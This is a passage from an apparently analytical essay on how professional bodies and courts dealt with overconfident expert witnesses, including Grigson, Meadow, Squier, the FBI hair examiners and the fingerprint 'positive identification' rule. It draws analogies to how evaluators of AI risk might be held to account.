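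The Supreme Court upheld the death sentence by six votes to three. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, compared a ban on such testimony to asking the Court to "disinvent the wheel". He reasoned that if ordinary jurors could predict dangerousness, it made little sense to stop psychiatrists from doing so. He noted that the APA had not claimed that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that some psychiatrists disagreed with it. White trusted lawyers to expose bad predictions through cross-examination and opposing experts. He suggested that an expert's extreme certainty made the defence's job easier. At a hearing after the trial, a psychiatrist called by Barefoot's lawyers had said that a hospital would throw out a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure of something without examining the patient.

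But the jurors who sentenced Barefoot never heard that psychiatrist, because the defence had called no expert at the trial. Texas law at the time allowed $500 for investigation and expert witnesses when a defendant could not afford them. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, doubted that cross-examination would have been enough, because jurors tend to trust doctors and a lawyer can't easily challenge a conclusion that rests on clinical intuition. He cited research in which judges deciding whether to commit people to hospital accepted psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness about 87% of the time.

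Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The Court had decided only that the Constitution did not forbid the testimony, so the profession could still discipline the psychiatrists who gave it.

### How the predictions turned out

Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit whose lawyers represent prisoners on death row, later obtained the prison disciplinary records of 155 people whom Texas juries had sentenced to death after a prosecution expert predicted that they would commit more violence. Eight (5%) had committed a serious assault, meaning one that caused an injury needing more than first aid. None had killed again. Another 31 had no recorded violations, and the rest had committed lesser violations, in some cases possessing cookies or jalapeños.

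The organisation's conclusion that the experts had been wrong 95% of the time was too strong. The Texas question concerned "criminal acts of violence", a broader category than serious assault, and set no time limit. Texas had already executed 67 of the prisoners, after an average of 12 years, so nobody can know what they would have done later. Another 40 were still on death row, where they had fewer opportunities to hurt anyone. The sample was incomplete, because it came from court opinions and from prosecutors who agreed to supply cases. When the prison system could not find any records for two prisoners, the study counted them among those with no violations.

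The most informative group is the 48 prisoners whose death sentences the state had reduced. They had served an average of about 21 years, many of them mostly outside death row, and two (4%) had committed a serious assault. Other researchers cited by Texas Defender Service examined the records of more than 6,000 murderers in Texas prisons and projected that about 17% would commit a serious assault over 40 years. Even at that rate, a psychiatrist who always predicted serious violence in prison would be wrong in about five out of six cases.

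Some of these people did kill again. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* describes 92 capital murderers whose sentences Texas commuted to life imprisonment between 1974 and 1988. Two of them murdered again, one in prison and one after release. Dekleva adds that years on death row may have changed the prisoners in such studies, and that later Texas inmates may be more violent. These are good reasons to put the risk at 5% or 20% instead of zero, but they don't come close to justifying 100%.

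Grigson received some of this feedback himself. In 1988 a Dallas prosecutor sent him an investigator's report showing that several prisoners he had predicted would be violent were causing no problems, and asked him to keep it confidential. Grigson had also testified against Randall Dale Adams, an innocent man whom a jury sentenced to death for killing a Dallas police officer, and had said that nothing known in the world could change him. Adams left prison in 1989, after more than 12 years without a disciplinary violation, because the real killer had confessed on tape. Weather forecasters became better calibrated when they saw their results, but Grigson kept making the same kind of prediction, and prosecutors continued to hire him.

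### Two reprimands and an expulsion

The APA had sent Grigson letters of reprimand in 1980 and 1982 over this type of testimony. Matt Zaitchik's *Burying Dr. Death* (1990), a magazine article about a Colorado murder trial, shows how little effect the letters had on him and how a defence lawyer could use them. The lawyer, Terri Brake, needed a court order to make Grigson produce the letters. She then showed them to him in front of the jury and asked if he was ethical. He said he was, and that opponents of the death penalty had controlled the APA.

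Brake also asked Grigson about his claim to be 100% certain. Grigson answered that he had never said he was 100% accurate, only that he believed in his opinion 100%. The sociologist Henry Steadman, testifying for the defence, pointed out that believing you are right is not the same as being right. Barefoot's jury had lacked this explanation of the difference between confidence and calibration. The defendant, Frank Orona, did not receive a death sentence. The reprimands may have helped, but the jury also heard five defence experts, so it's impossible to say how much.

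Five years later, the APA and its Texas branch, the Texas Society of Psychiatric Physicians, expelled Grigson. Laura Beil reported in *Groups expel psychiatrist known for murder cases* that the APA expelled him for diagnosing people without first examining them and for telling courts that he could predict future violence with 100% certainty. Grigson had sued the APA the year before to prevent the expulsion, and lost. He attributed the decision to his work for prosecutors and chose not to appeal.

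Some psychiatrists thought the APA had gone too far. Dan Myers, the incoming president of the Texas society's north Texas chapter, told Beil that psychiatrists should treat the value of hypothetical questions and the possibility of predicting violence as academic disputes rather than ethical ones. That is a reasonable objection to the first ground, since experts in many fields answer hypothetical questions in court, but a much weaker one to the second. A psychiatrist can believe that violence is predictable without believing that anyone can predict it perfectly. When Texas defended its use of psychiatric predictions at the later hearing in Barefoot's case, its own experts said only that further violence was highly likely.

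The second ground also meant that the APA did not have to wait for results. It only had to show that Grigson had claimed a certainty that nobody in the field could have. The AANS had not had to wait in Austin's case either, because he had made an unsupported claim about his colleagues. Even so, the APA did not expel Grigson until 17 years after Barefoot's trial and more than ten years after Barefoot's death.

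### What expulsion changed

Expulsion did not affect Grigson's medical licence, which the state controlled. As Charles Ewing noted in *"Dr. Death" and the Case for an Ethical Ban* (1983), the APA's ethical principles called for it to decide case by case whether to report an ethics finding to the licensing authorities, rather than report it automatically. Expulsion also did not prevent Grigson from testifying. He told Beil that he expected lawyers to bring it up in court, as they had the reprimands.

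Grigson probably did testify less after his expulsion. In December 1995 the newspaper *Texas Lawyer* reported "little demand" for his testimony in Texas capital cases. His lawsuit against the APA had put his total at about 150 capital trials, and the figure most often given for his career is 167. If both figures are right, he testified in about 17 more trials before his death in 2004, or roughly two a year, compared with five a year over the previous three decades. The estimate is rough because he gave different totals at different trials.

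The expulsion may not have been the main reason demand for Grigson fell. By 1995, Adams's release and a well-known documentary about the case, *The Thin Blue Line*, had damaged his reputation. Dekleva attributes a wider decline in psychiatric testimony, and in the use of hypotheticals, to a series of Texas rulings. Under these rulings, a defendant who wanted to present psychiatric evidence based on an interview could also have to accept an examination by the state's expert. But the first came in 1996, after the *Texas Lawyer* report, so the rulings cannot explain the early fall in demand for Grigson.

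Courts did not treat the expulsion as a reason to exclude similar testimony from other experts. In 2004 Texas Defender Service was still complaining that Texas judges routinely admitted predictions from people who had never met the defendant. The APA had made one witness less attractive to hire, but prosecutors could find others. The APA had more influence over what psychiatrists learned to regard as misconduct. Psychiatric Times' *Death's Conviction* (2010), a psychiatrist's recollection of meeting Grigson, mentions that teachers on a national review course used videos of his testimony as examples of unethical practice. The same writer had watched Grigson win over a hostile audience of psychiatrists after his expulsion, which suggests that White expected a lot from cross-examination.

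### The Goldwater rule

The APA's other rule on overreaching grew out of a magazine poll. In 1964 *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit, and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. The magazine put the number 1,189 on its cover, which was just under half of those who replied and less than 10% of those asked. Some of the psychiatrists who called him unfit diagnosed him with conditions such as schizophrenia, although they knew him only as a public figure.

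Goldwater lost the election, so nobody could find out what kind of president he would have been. He sued the magazine and its publisher, Ralph Ginzburg, for libel, but not the psychiatrists who had answered the poll. As a public figure, Goldwater had to prove that the defendants had known their statements were false or had recklessly disregarded the truth. In 1968 a jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

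In 1973 the APA added what became known as the Goldwater rule to its ethical principles. The rule allows psychiatrists to talk to the public about psychiatric matters in general, but forbids them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and have proper authorisation to speak.

The APA's ethics committee widened the rule in March 2017, two months after Donald Trump became president. Many psychiatrists had understood it as a ban on diagnosis. The committee said that it covered any opinion on a public figure's behaviour, speech or emotional state that drew on psychiatric training, even if the psychiatrist believed the person was a danger to the country. It also covered statements that someone did not have a mental illness, so on paper the rule applies equally to alarm and reassurance.

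### Who has been punished

The APA is not publicly known to have punished any member for commenting on a politician or celebrity, even during the Trump presidency, when many psychiatrists did so in books and newspapers. It may have reprimanded some members privately, since reprimands can stay private, as Grigson's did until a court ordered him to produce them. An unknown expulsion is less likely, because expulsions are hard to hide.

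Grigson is the closest example, because the first ground for his expulsion, diagnosis without examination, matches the central prohibition of the Goldwater rule. In 1983, Ewing had argued that the same part of the APA's principles barred such opinions in court. This is debatable, because the APA wrote the rule in response to comments in the press, and in 2017 its ethics committee said that psychiatrists may give opinions without an examination when a court has authorised them to. On the committee's reading, the charge about 100% certainty is now the stronger of the two grounds.

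Bandy Lee, a forensic psychiatrist who taught at Yale University, is the best-known person to lose a position in a dispute over the rule. She was no longer an APA member, having left about ten years before she edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), in which mental health professionals warned about the president. Lee argued that she was assessing how dangerous Trump was, not diagnosing him, and she thought she could do this from his public behaviour.

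In January 2020 Lee suggested on Twitter that Alan Dershowitz, one of Trump's lawyers, had taken on the president's symptoms, and referred to a "shared psychosis". Dershowitz complained to Yale. The university ended Lee's unpaid teaching appointment that year, and the head of its psychiatry department told her that her repeated breaches of the Goldwater rule had raised doubts about her understanding of professional ethics. Lee sued in 2021, arguing that Yale had broken its promises of academic freedom. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022, finding that Yale's general statements about academic freedom gave her no contractual right to reappointment. An appeals court agreed in 2023.

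Neither court decided whether Lee had broken the rule, or whether the rule was a good one. Yale could apply a standard written by an association she did not belong to because it controlled her faculty appointment. A state licensing board that did the same would have been bound by the First Amendment, which does not apply to a private university. Lee kept her licence and continued to comment on Trump.

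### Whether the rule is a good one

Supporters' first argument for the rule is that the psychiatrist hasn't examined the person. A psychiatrist watching a politician on television sees a performance, often edited, and can't ask questions, test other explanations or read medical records. The 1964 poll is good evidence of what can happen, since psychiatrists disagreed about whether the same public figure was fit for office, and the magazine used their professional standing to make the result look scientific.

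The other main argument for the rule is that public figures have not consented to be assessed. Patients agree to a psychiatric assessment, or a court orders one, and there are limits on what the psychiatrist may do with the findings. If psychiatrists diagnosed public figures without their consent, other people might become reluctant to seek treatment. The ethics committee added that casual diagnosis of disliked politicians can increase the stigma of mental illness. These reasons would support the rule even if every opinion were accurate.

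Critics reply that the rule silences the people best able to give a warning, and that voters will discuss a president's mental state anyway, with less help from psychiatrists. Lee and her supporters compared their position to a therapist's duty to warn someone whom a patient threatens to harm. The APA answered that this duty arises from treating a patient, and none of them had treated Trump. The APA seems right about the law, but that doesn't settle whether the public would be better off hearing the warning.

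The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam also objected on scientific grounds. They argued in *The Goldwater Rule* (2018) that a valid assessment does not always require an interview, and that long records of behaviour and reports from people who know the subject can be informative. Dekleva describes a similar disagreement among psychiatrists over whether an expert can score a standard psychopathy checklist from files alone. Some researchers urged extreme caution, while others thought that files might produce scores that were too low. A president leaves a much longer public record than most patients do, but it may not show what a psychiatrist needs to know.

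The rule also binds only APA members. Psychiatrists can leave the APA, as Lee did, and the rule never bound psychologists or journalists. In July 2017 the American Psychoanalytic Association, a separate body, told its members that it did not regard their political commentary as an ethical matter. The rule may therefore restrain the psychiatrists most eager to diagnose on television less than it restrains cautious ones who value their membership.

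The rule's main weakness as a way to correct overconfidence is that it bans a kind of opinion and does not measure accuracy, so nobody applying it has to check whether earlier opinions were right. A psychiatrist who studied years of recordings and then said there was a 30% chance that a president had a particular disorder would break the rule, even with an excellent record on such estimates. One who examined the president with permission could announce a diagnosis with complete certainty without breaking it.

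A version of the Goldwater rule for AI would be easy to enforce but probably harmful. Suppose experts could comment on a model's risks only after testing it with the developer's authorisation. Commentators who work from published safety reports, as Mowshowitz does, would break the rule. A developer could silence a critic by refusing access, and the evaluators it did admit would have even more reason to stay on good terms with it. The rule would also have less benefit to offset these harms, because AI models lack the claim to medical privacy that politicians have. The charge of false certainty against Grigson would be a better precedent, since it would limit how much certainty experts could claim and not who could speak. But few AI experts claim 100% certainty, and a professional body would still need another way to judge those who claim 95%.

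## Medicine: Roy Meadow, Waney Squier and the British regulator

Expulsion ended Grigson's membership, but he could still practise. In Britain, doctors must be on the General Medical Council (GMC) register to practise, and a disciplinary panel can remove them, or "strike them off", for misconduct. Panels struck off two prominent doctors over their expert evidence about harm to babies. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, had helped prosecutors convict a mother of murder. Waney Squier, a pathologist, had given evidence for parents and carers accused of abuse. Meadow won his appeal, and Squier won hers in part.

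### One in 73 million

In November 1999 Sally Clark, an English solicitor, stood trial for murdering her two baby sons. The prosecution used Meadow's evidence to rebut the suggestion that they had died of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, in which a baby dies and doctors cannot find a cause. Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a low-risk family was 1 in 73 million. According to Marcovitch, in *Some relief for expert witnesses*, he had taken the figure from the draft of an official report on infant deaths. The calculation starts with an estimated chance of 1 in 8,543 that one baby in such a family will die this way, and squares it:

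(1/8,543)² = 1/72,982,849

Meadow compared this to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

Squaring the risk of one cot death is correct only if the first death has no bearing on the chance of a second. Otherwise, the second factor must be the risk for a family that has already lost a baby. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever contributed to the first death may still be present. If, for illustration, one cot death made another ten times as likely, the chance of two would be 10/8,543², or about 1 in 7.3 million. An AI developer could make the same mistake with safeguards. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if the attacks that get past the first are no more likely than others to get past the second.

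The second error would have remained even if 1 in 73 million had been right. That figure is the chance that a low-risk family picked at random will suffer two cot deaths. The jury had to decide whether Clark had killed her two babies, given that both had died. Double murders of babies are also extremely rare, so the jury needed to compare the probabilities of the two explanations. Suppose that parents murder two babies in one family in 730 million. There would then be ten double cot deaths for every double murder, and if those were the only possible explanations, a mother about whom the jury knew nothing else would have a 91% chance of being innocent. If double murders were instead ten times as common as double cot deaths, her chance of being innocent would be about 9%, still far higher than 1 in 73 million.

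Statisticians call this error the prosecutor's fallacy. The jury could make it even if Meadow never stated it explicitly. The Irish Times' *Meadow struck off for 'grave error' at trial* reports that the GMC panel blamed him for the "false implication" that there was only a 1 in 73 million chance that Clark had not killed her children.

### Struck off and restored

The jury convicted Clark, and her first appeal failed in 2000. She won her second in January 2003 because the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed important material. The judges did not hear full argument about the statistics, but said they would "in all probability" have allowed the appeal on that ground too. Clark's father then complained to the GMC.

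In July 2005 a GMC panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off. It accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, but found that he had testified about statistics without telling the court how little he understood the subject, and that he should have taken particular care because he was famous. The panel's chairwoman, Mary Clark-Glass, called his continuing "misguided belief in the truth of your arguments" disturbing, The Independent reported. The panel therefore treated his sincerity almost as an aggravating factor. It could instead have reprimanded him, restricted his practice or suspended him for up to a year. Meadow had already retired, so being struck off damaged his reputation more than his livelihood.

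Mr Justice Collins overturned the decision in the High Court in February 2006. He thought Meadow had made an honest mistake, had not hidden where the figure came from and had never claimed to be a statistician. Meadow also knew the defence had access to its own experts, and expected them to challenge him. The panel had described Meadow's conduct as fundamentally incompatible with what the public expects of a doctor. Collins wrote that this description "approaches the irrational".

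### Whether witnesses should be immune from discipline

Collins also made a much broader ruling. English law had long prevented people from suing witnesses over their evidence in court, even if it was dishonest, so that witnesses could speak without fear, though they could still be prosecuted for perjury. Collins extended this immunity to professional discipline, ruling that a regulator could act against an expert witness only if the judge who had heard the evidence referred the expert to it. The Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) records that Meadow's side had not raised the point in its grounds of appeal. The GMC appealed, and the Attorney General intervened to support it.

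In October 2006 all three appeal judges rejected the immunity. The most senior, Sir Anthony Clarke, agreed with the Attorney General that the threat of discipline helps to deter experts from giving partisan evidence. In *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow* (Peacock and Foster, 2006), two barristers debated whether this was right. Peacock pointed out that immunity reassures witnesses only if they can count on it when they speak, and under Collins's scheme they would have had to wait for the judge's decision. Foster answered that experts fear discipline more than a lawsuit, because an insurer can pay damages but can't restore a doctor's career. He trusted trial judges to sort the serious complaints from the rest.

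Foster is probably right about the fear. But Collins conceded that an expert might escape if the court did not recognise their failings. Courts can easily miss overconfidence because they call experts on subjects they lack the knowledge to judge themselves.

The judges split two to one on Meadow's own conduct, with the majority holding that he was not guilty of serious professional misconduct (Judicial Communications Office, *Media summary of Judgment*, 2006). Lord Justice Auld did find some misconduct, because Meadow should have disclosed his lack of expertise. But Meadow had believed his evidence, and Auld thought that a regulator must consider the setting in which an expert speaks, since in a courtroom the lawyers and the judge control the questions and even experienced witnesses say ill-considered things under pressure. Lord Justice Thorpe agreed that the failings were not extreme. Clarke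 dissented. He considered it serious that Meadow had not warned the court that the figure was outside his field, since a warning would have allowed someone to check it. By then the GMC was no longer asking to have Meadow struck off, so he would have stayed on the register in any case.

Clarke and the majority also disagreed about when the outcome of the trial mattered. Manley's *The Meadow effect* explains that Clarke would have considered it only when choosing the penalty, while the majority considered it when deciding how serious the misconduct was. Manley worried that, under the majority's approach, experts who slant their evidence for whoever hires them would have little to fear if the other side won anyway. Clarke's approach would suit AI better, because a body that gave much weight to outcomes would tend to act only after a disaster.

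### Waney Squier

Squier had been a consultant at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford since 1984, examining children's brain tissue. She also advised courts about babies with head injuries. Most specialists in this area believe that bleeding over the surface of the brain, bleeding in the retinas and disturbed brain function together strongly suggest abuse, even when the baby has no other injuries. Squier at first agreed, but by about 2002 she had come to doubt this. In 2010 a police agency complained to the GMC about her.

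The charges covered Squier's evidence about six babies. In March 2016, after a hearing that began in October 2015, a tribunal struck her off. It found that she had given opinions outside her field, made claims with too little evidence and cited research that did not support her. It concluded that she had deliberately misled courts and been dishonest. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court stresses in *Squier v GMC* that none of the charges concerned her position on shaken baby syndrome.

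In *Squier v General Medical Council* (2016), Mr Justice Mitting of the High Court reviewed the tribunal's findings and rejected many of them. The tribunal had quoted testimony as coming from one case when Squier had given it in another. It had said there was no evidence that one baby's bleeding was only on the left side, although several doctors had recorded that it was. Its most serious mistake concerned her claim that she had once asked a surgeon to try to damage a membrane around the brain, to see how tough it was. The tribunal's legal adviser told her that she could refuse to answer questions about this without it counting against her. She did so, and the tribunal then called the claim untruthful, which amounted to accusing her of perjury. Mitting decided that he could not rely on the tribunal's view of her honesty.

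The findings about misused research mostly held up in two of the family court cases.

| What Squier cited the research to support | What the research reported |
|---|---|
| Short falls at home can cause serious bleeding inside the head | The study did include such falls, but the retinal bleeding they caused was always mild, and severe retinal bleeding pointed to abuse |
| Accidental falls at home can cause bleeding in both the brain and the eye | Three children, two of whom had fallen down concrete stairs or onto a concrete floor, and all of whom survived |
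| There are "well described cases" of babies who choked and then had these kinds of bleeding | Two babies, both of whom had been shaken hard by their fathers, reportedly to stop them choking |

Mitting noted that Squier often cited a paper for a "nugget" when its conclusion contradicted her view. She had told the tribunal that she understood the research very well, so he inferred that she must have known she was presenting these papers unfairly. He upheld the finding that she had deliberately misled about them. But he thought the tribunal should not have found her dishonest, because everyone accepted that her views were genuine and nobody had suggested an ulterior motive.

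Squier's case is hard to classify under the four faults described earlier, because she sincerely believed her conclusion and knew the subject but misrepresented the evidence for it. An AI researcher convinced that a model is dangerous, or safe, could do the same by quoting the one result that supports this view from a paper that otherwise supports the opposite conclusion.

Squier returned to the register under conditions that prevented her from giving expert evidence, according to QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Squier v GMC (2016) EWHC 2739*. This restriction suited the fault much better than striking her off, because Mitting knew of no criticism of her ordinary hospital work. A professional body with similar powers over AI evaluators could stop someone from signing public safety assessments but let them keep running tests.

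### Whether doctors became less willing to testify

Collins wrote in 2006 that the decision to strike Meadow off had made doctors more reluctant to take part in court cases, especially in the family courts. Foster called paediatricians' reluctance "common knowledge" and added that Thorpe had confirmed it. All three were well placed to hear about a shortage of experts, but none of their published remarks included counts of how many doctors the courts had approached, or how many had refused, before and after July 2005. Foster was also arguing for immunity, which a shortage would help to justify.

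Even a count might not have shown that the GMC was responsible. Complaints against doctors in child protection work had reportedly risen fivefold by 2004, a year before the panel struck Meadow off. Marcovitch, who chaired GMC panels, put some of the blame on pressure groups and a naive press. Between 2007 and 2012, only three psychiatrists faced a GMC panel over their work for the courts, so formal action remained rare in at least one specialty. Doctors may still have been afraid to do court work, which is optional for most of them, because losing their registration would end their career.

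It also matters which experts withdraw. An article from J S Publications quotes Louise Shorter of the group Inside Justice, who feared that the decision against Squier would "only serve to silence experts" with new knowledge. Squier's barrister told the High Court that few people were able to give evidence in such cases and even fewer were willing. If that is right, losing two or three of them could leave some accused parents without an expert, while prosecutors could still call experts who hold the majority view. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence about Meadow. Discipline probably discouraged some doctors from testifying, but nobody has shown how many.

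### Telling overconfidence from dissent

Mitting could compare what Squier had written about a paper with the paper itself, without deciding who was right about shaken babies. Any judge should reach the same answer, whether or not they accepted her theory. Similarly, a statistician could have found the mistake in Meadow's calculation without knowing whether Clark was guilty.

Tribunals find it harder to decide whether experts have strayed outside their field. The three signs of shaking belong to different specialties, so almost anyone who supports or disputes the theory has to discuss someone else's subject. Mitting called the boundary "imprecise" and thought the tribunal should have acknowledged this. He would also have preferred a chair with experience as a judge. In 2014 the High Court decided that Richard Pool, a psychiatrist, had not been qualified to assess another professional's fitness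 to work. It considered his training, the kind of post he had held and his entry on the specialist register, which has no equivalent for AI risk.

Even a neutral rule can affect dissenters more than others. Experts who share the majority view may also cite research selectively, but nobody checks unless someone complains. The main medical witnesses against Squier all held the majority view, although Mitting accepted that the tribunal was entitled to reject the suggestion of bias. In 1995, an English family judge ruled that an expert who advances a disputed hypothesis has a "very heavy duty" to say that it is controversial and to show the court everything that contradicts it. A professional body could hardly impose that duty only on dissenters about AI extinction, because there is no settled majority view on the subject.

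The GMC has not punished every expert whose evidence judges disliked. *Experts exonerated* (Gooderham, 2007) reports that the GMC cleared Jayne Donegan, a family doctor whose evidence about the MMR vaccine had been called "junk science" in court. Her acquittal suggests that the GMC could distinguish a rejected opinion from misconduct, although one case can't show that it did so consistently.

Squier's sixth case involved exaggerated doubt. She had suggested that HIV might have caused a baby's brain damage and recommended that Jeanne Bell, a leading specialist, examine the brain. Bell did not think it was HIV but said she could not be absolutely certain. Squier then wrote that HIV "cannot be fully excluded". Her statement was literally true and resembles what AI developers have said about their models and biological weapons. Mitting agreed with the tribunal that Squier had been irresponsible,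 because Bell's report and a negative test had all but ruled HIV out. But he did not think she had misled the court, which could read Bell's report for itself. Neither doctor gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed.

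## Forensic science: overstated testimony and rules on wording

The GMC judged Meadow and Squier individually, by comparing what they did with what a careful colleague would have done. That method fails if colleagues overstate their conclusions too. The FBI's hair examiners did so for decades, as did American fingerprint examiners, whose professional association threatened to discipline members for expressing doubt. US authorities have since tried to correct overstatement mainly by restricting the words experts may use.

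### The FBI hair review

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They could see whether a hair from a crime scene looked like a suspect's, but nobody knew how many other people had hair that looked the same. In 1980 an FBI analyst gave this kind of evidence to a Washington jury in the murder trial of Santae Tribble, a teenager. *Bad Hair*, an article on the legal response to such cases, notes that there was little other evidence against him besides a police informant, and that several witnesses placed him in another state. DNA tests later showed that none of the hairs, which came from the killer's stocking mask, was Tribble's and that one came from a dog. A judge exonerated him in 2012.

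Tribble was one of three people exonerated between 2009 and 2012 after FBI hair examiners had testified against them. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an article by the director of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), describes the review that followed. The FBI and the Justice Department agreed with NACDL and the Innocence Project, which represents wrongly convicted prisoners, on what a hair examiner could legitimately have told a court. The FBI and the two organisations then reviewed old transcripts independently and tried to settle any differences. They looked for three types of overstatement. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains the first two in plain terms.

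| Type of overstatement | What the examiner told the court | Why it went too far |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a match | The hair came from one particular person and nobody else | Hairs do not differ enough under a microscope to identify one person |
| Giving odds | A probability or other statistical weight | Nobody had measured how common the features were |
| Relying on experience | The number of cases or hairs the examiner had studied, as a reason to trust the match | Examiners seldom learned whether their earlier matches had been right |

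The first results came out in April 2015. According to Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), the reviewers had found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution, and 257 of them (96%) contained overstatements. Juries had sentenced defendants to death in at least 35 of the trials, and 33 of those contained overstatements. Nine of the 33 defendants had been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had overstated their findings in testimony or in a laboratory report. (NACDL's article gives the total as 27.)

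An examiner could overstate the evidence for a match that happened to be correct, so these figures do not mean that 96% of the defendants were innocent, or even that the hairs came from someone else. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) reported that examiners had overstated matches in ways that favoured prosecutors. But the 268 trials were those in which the testimony had helped prosecutors, so the review could not show how often examiners overstated evidence for the defence.

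The reviewers decided what the technique could support, then compared each statement with that limit. As in the cases against Austin and Grigson, they didn't have to find out whether the conclusions were right. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Case Review Guidelines for Transcript Review* adapted the same questions for teams of two lawyers and one scientist. A professional body could similarly decide what a given test of an AI model can establish, then check evaluators' published reports against that limit.

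### What happened to the examiners

The 2015 announcement included promises of an investigation of the laboratory, notices to defendants and free DNA tests in some cases, but not of any action against the examiners. The cases dated from before 2000, so many of the examiners had probably left the FBI. Charging them with breaking a rule would also have been hard, since the FBI had no written standards for their testimony until 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times.

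*The FBI Laboratory*, a 1997 report by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that FBI examiner Michael Malone had falsely testified that he had personally tested the strength of a purse strap. A colleague had complained in 1989, but the head of Malone's section did not ensure a proper investigation. Malone retired in 1999. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2014) concluded that his evidence had helped to convict Donald Gates, an innocent man whom a court exonerated 27 years later, and that courts had reversed at least five other convictions because of Malone's work. While preparing that report, the Inspector General learned that Malone was working for the FBI again, as a contractor doing background checks.

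The delays had worse consequences for some defendants. A Justice Department task force was supposed to identify cases affected by the problems described in the 1997 report. Four days after the report came out, a state executed a man whose case the task force had not yet identified. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the prosecutor later decided that the laboratory's evidence had been material to the conviction, and an independent scientist found the testimony overstated and incorrect.

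The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local hair examiners, who may have learned to testify the same way. The main body that accredited crime laboratories could have required them to review their old hair cases. In 2013 it only encouraged them to do so, according to the National Institute of Justice.

### A rule against expressing doubt

The hair examiners had no rule about how much certainty to express, but fingerprint examiners had one that required too much certainty. In August 1979 the International Association for Identification (IAI), their main professional association, declared that fingerprint identifications "are positive". Any member or certified examiner who reported or testified to a "possible, probable or likely" identification would be guilty of "conduct unbecoming". The IAI could bring charges against the member, and its certification board would reconsider a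 certified examiner's status. *The Report of the International Association for Identification, Standardization II Committee* (Polski, Smith and Garrett, 2010) reproduces the rule, which the IAI also sent to the attorney general of every state.

The IAI's members had been arguing about what to say when a smudged or partial print had too little detail for a firm identification. Laska (2011), a fingerprint examiner who supported the rule, explained that examiners were supposed to give one of three answers: this person left the print, this person did not, or the print is not good enough to tell. In Laska's view, the rule required examiners to be sure before reporting a match, but did not imply that they were infallible. It could protect defendants, because a jury would not hear that a poor print was "possibly" theirs.

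Examiners had no agreed standard for being sure. The IAI had decided in 1973 that there was no valid basis for requiring a minimum number of matching features, so examiners judged for themselves how much detail was enough. An examiner who thought a match was 95% likely then had to call it either certain or inconclusive. In Brier's terms, the rule allowed examiners to forecast only zero or one, or to give no forecast.

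Some members worried that a lawyer could force them to break the rule by demanding a probability while they were under oath. In 1980 the IAI amended the rule. Members still could not volunteer a "probable" match, but they could testify to one if a court required it, provided they added that the print could be someone else's.

The rule was in force in 2004, when the FBI linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Simon Cole's *More Than Zero* (2005) recounts that the government told a court its examiner considered the match "a 100% identification". Two more FBI examiners agreed, and so did Kenneth Moses, a respected independent examiner, who called the comparison "quite difficult" but stated that the print was Mayfield's. The Spanish police then identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according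 to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The IAI could have charged any of the examiners with misconduct for volunteering that the print was "probably" Mayfield's, but not for claiming certainty.

In February 2009 Robert Garrett, then the IAI's president, advised members to stop claiming to be infallible. The committee that he and Polski served on recommended repealing the rule, and the IAI did so in July 2010. The committee wanted to let examiners report "probable" matches if they were trained to use a statistical model that the IAI accepted as reliable, but it found that nobody had yet validated such a model for real cases. Laska feared that investigators would treat a "maybe" as a firm identification, and that courts would give a beginner's "maybe" the same weight as a veteran's.

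Repeal did little to change examiners' habits. *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many* (Swofford, Cole and King, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of IAI members and other fingerprint examiners. The survey received 301 responses after emails to about 1,700 people, so the sample may not be typical. Almost none of the respondents reported their findings as probabilities, and most of those who thought they did were mistaken. Two-thirds considered reporting probabilities inappropriate. Their most common worries were that defence lawyers would exploit the uncertainty and that others in the justice system would misunderstand it. The IAI's Chesapeake Bay Division still calls identifications "absolute conclusions" on its website, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, though the wording may simply be out of date.

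An association of AI evaluators could repeat the IAI's mistake by allowing its members to report only that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". A member who thought serious harm was 5% likely would then have to hide that doubt or refuse to give a finding.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

Two national reports challenged the certainty that the IAI had demanded. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a National Academy of Sciences (NAS) committee concluded that DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It rejected claims of a zero error rate as implausible. The committee wanted compulsory accreditation of laboratories and certification of examiners, and a new federal institute to enforce standards, but Congress did not create the institute.

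In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that if a method depends on an examiner's judgement, the only way to find out how well it works is to test many examiners on samples whose source the researchers already know and count the mistakes. By then there were two suitable fingerprint studies and one suitable firearms study.

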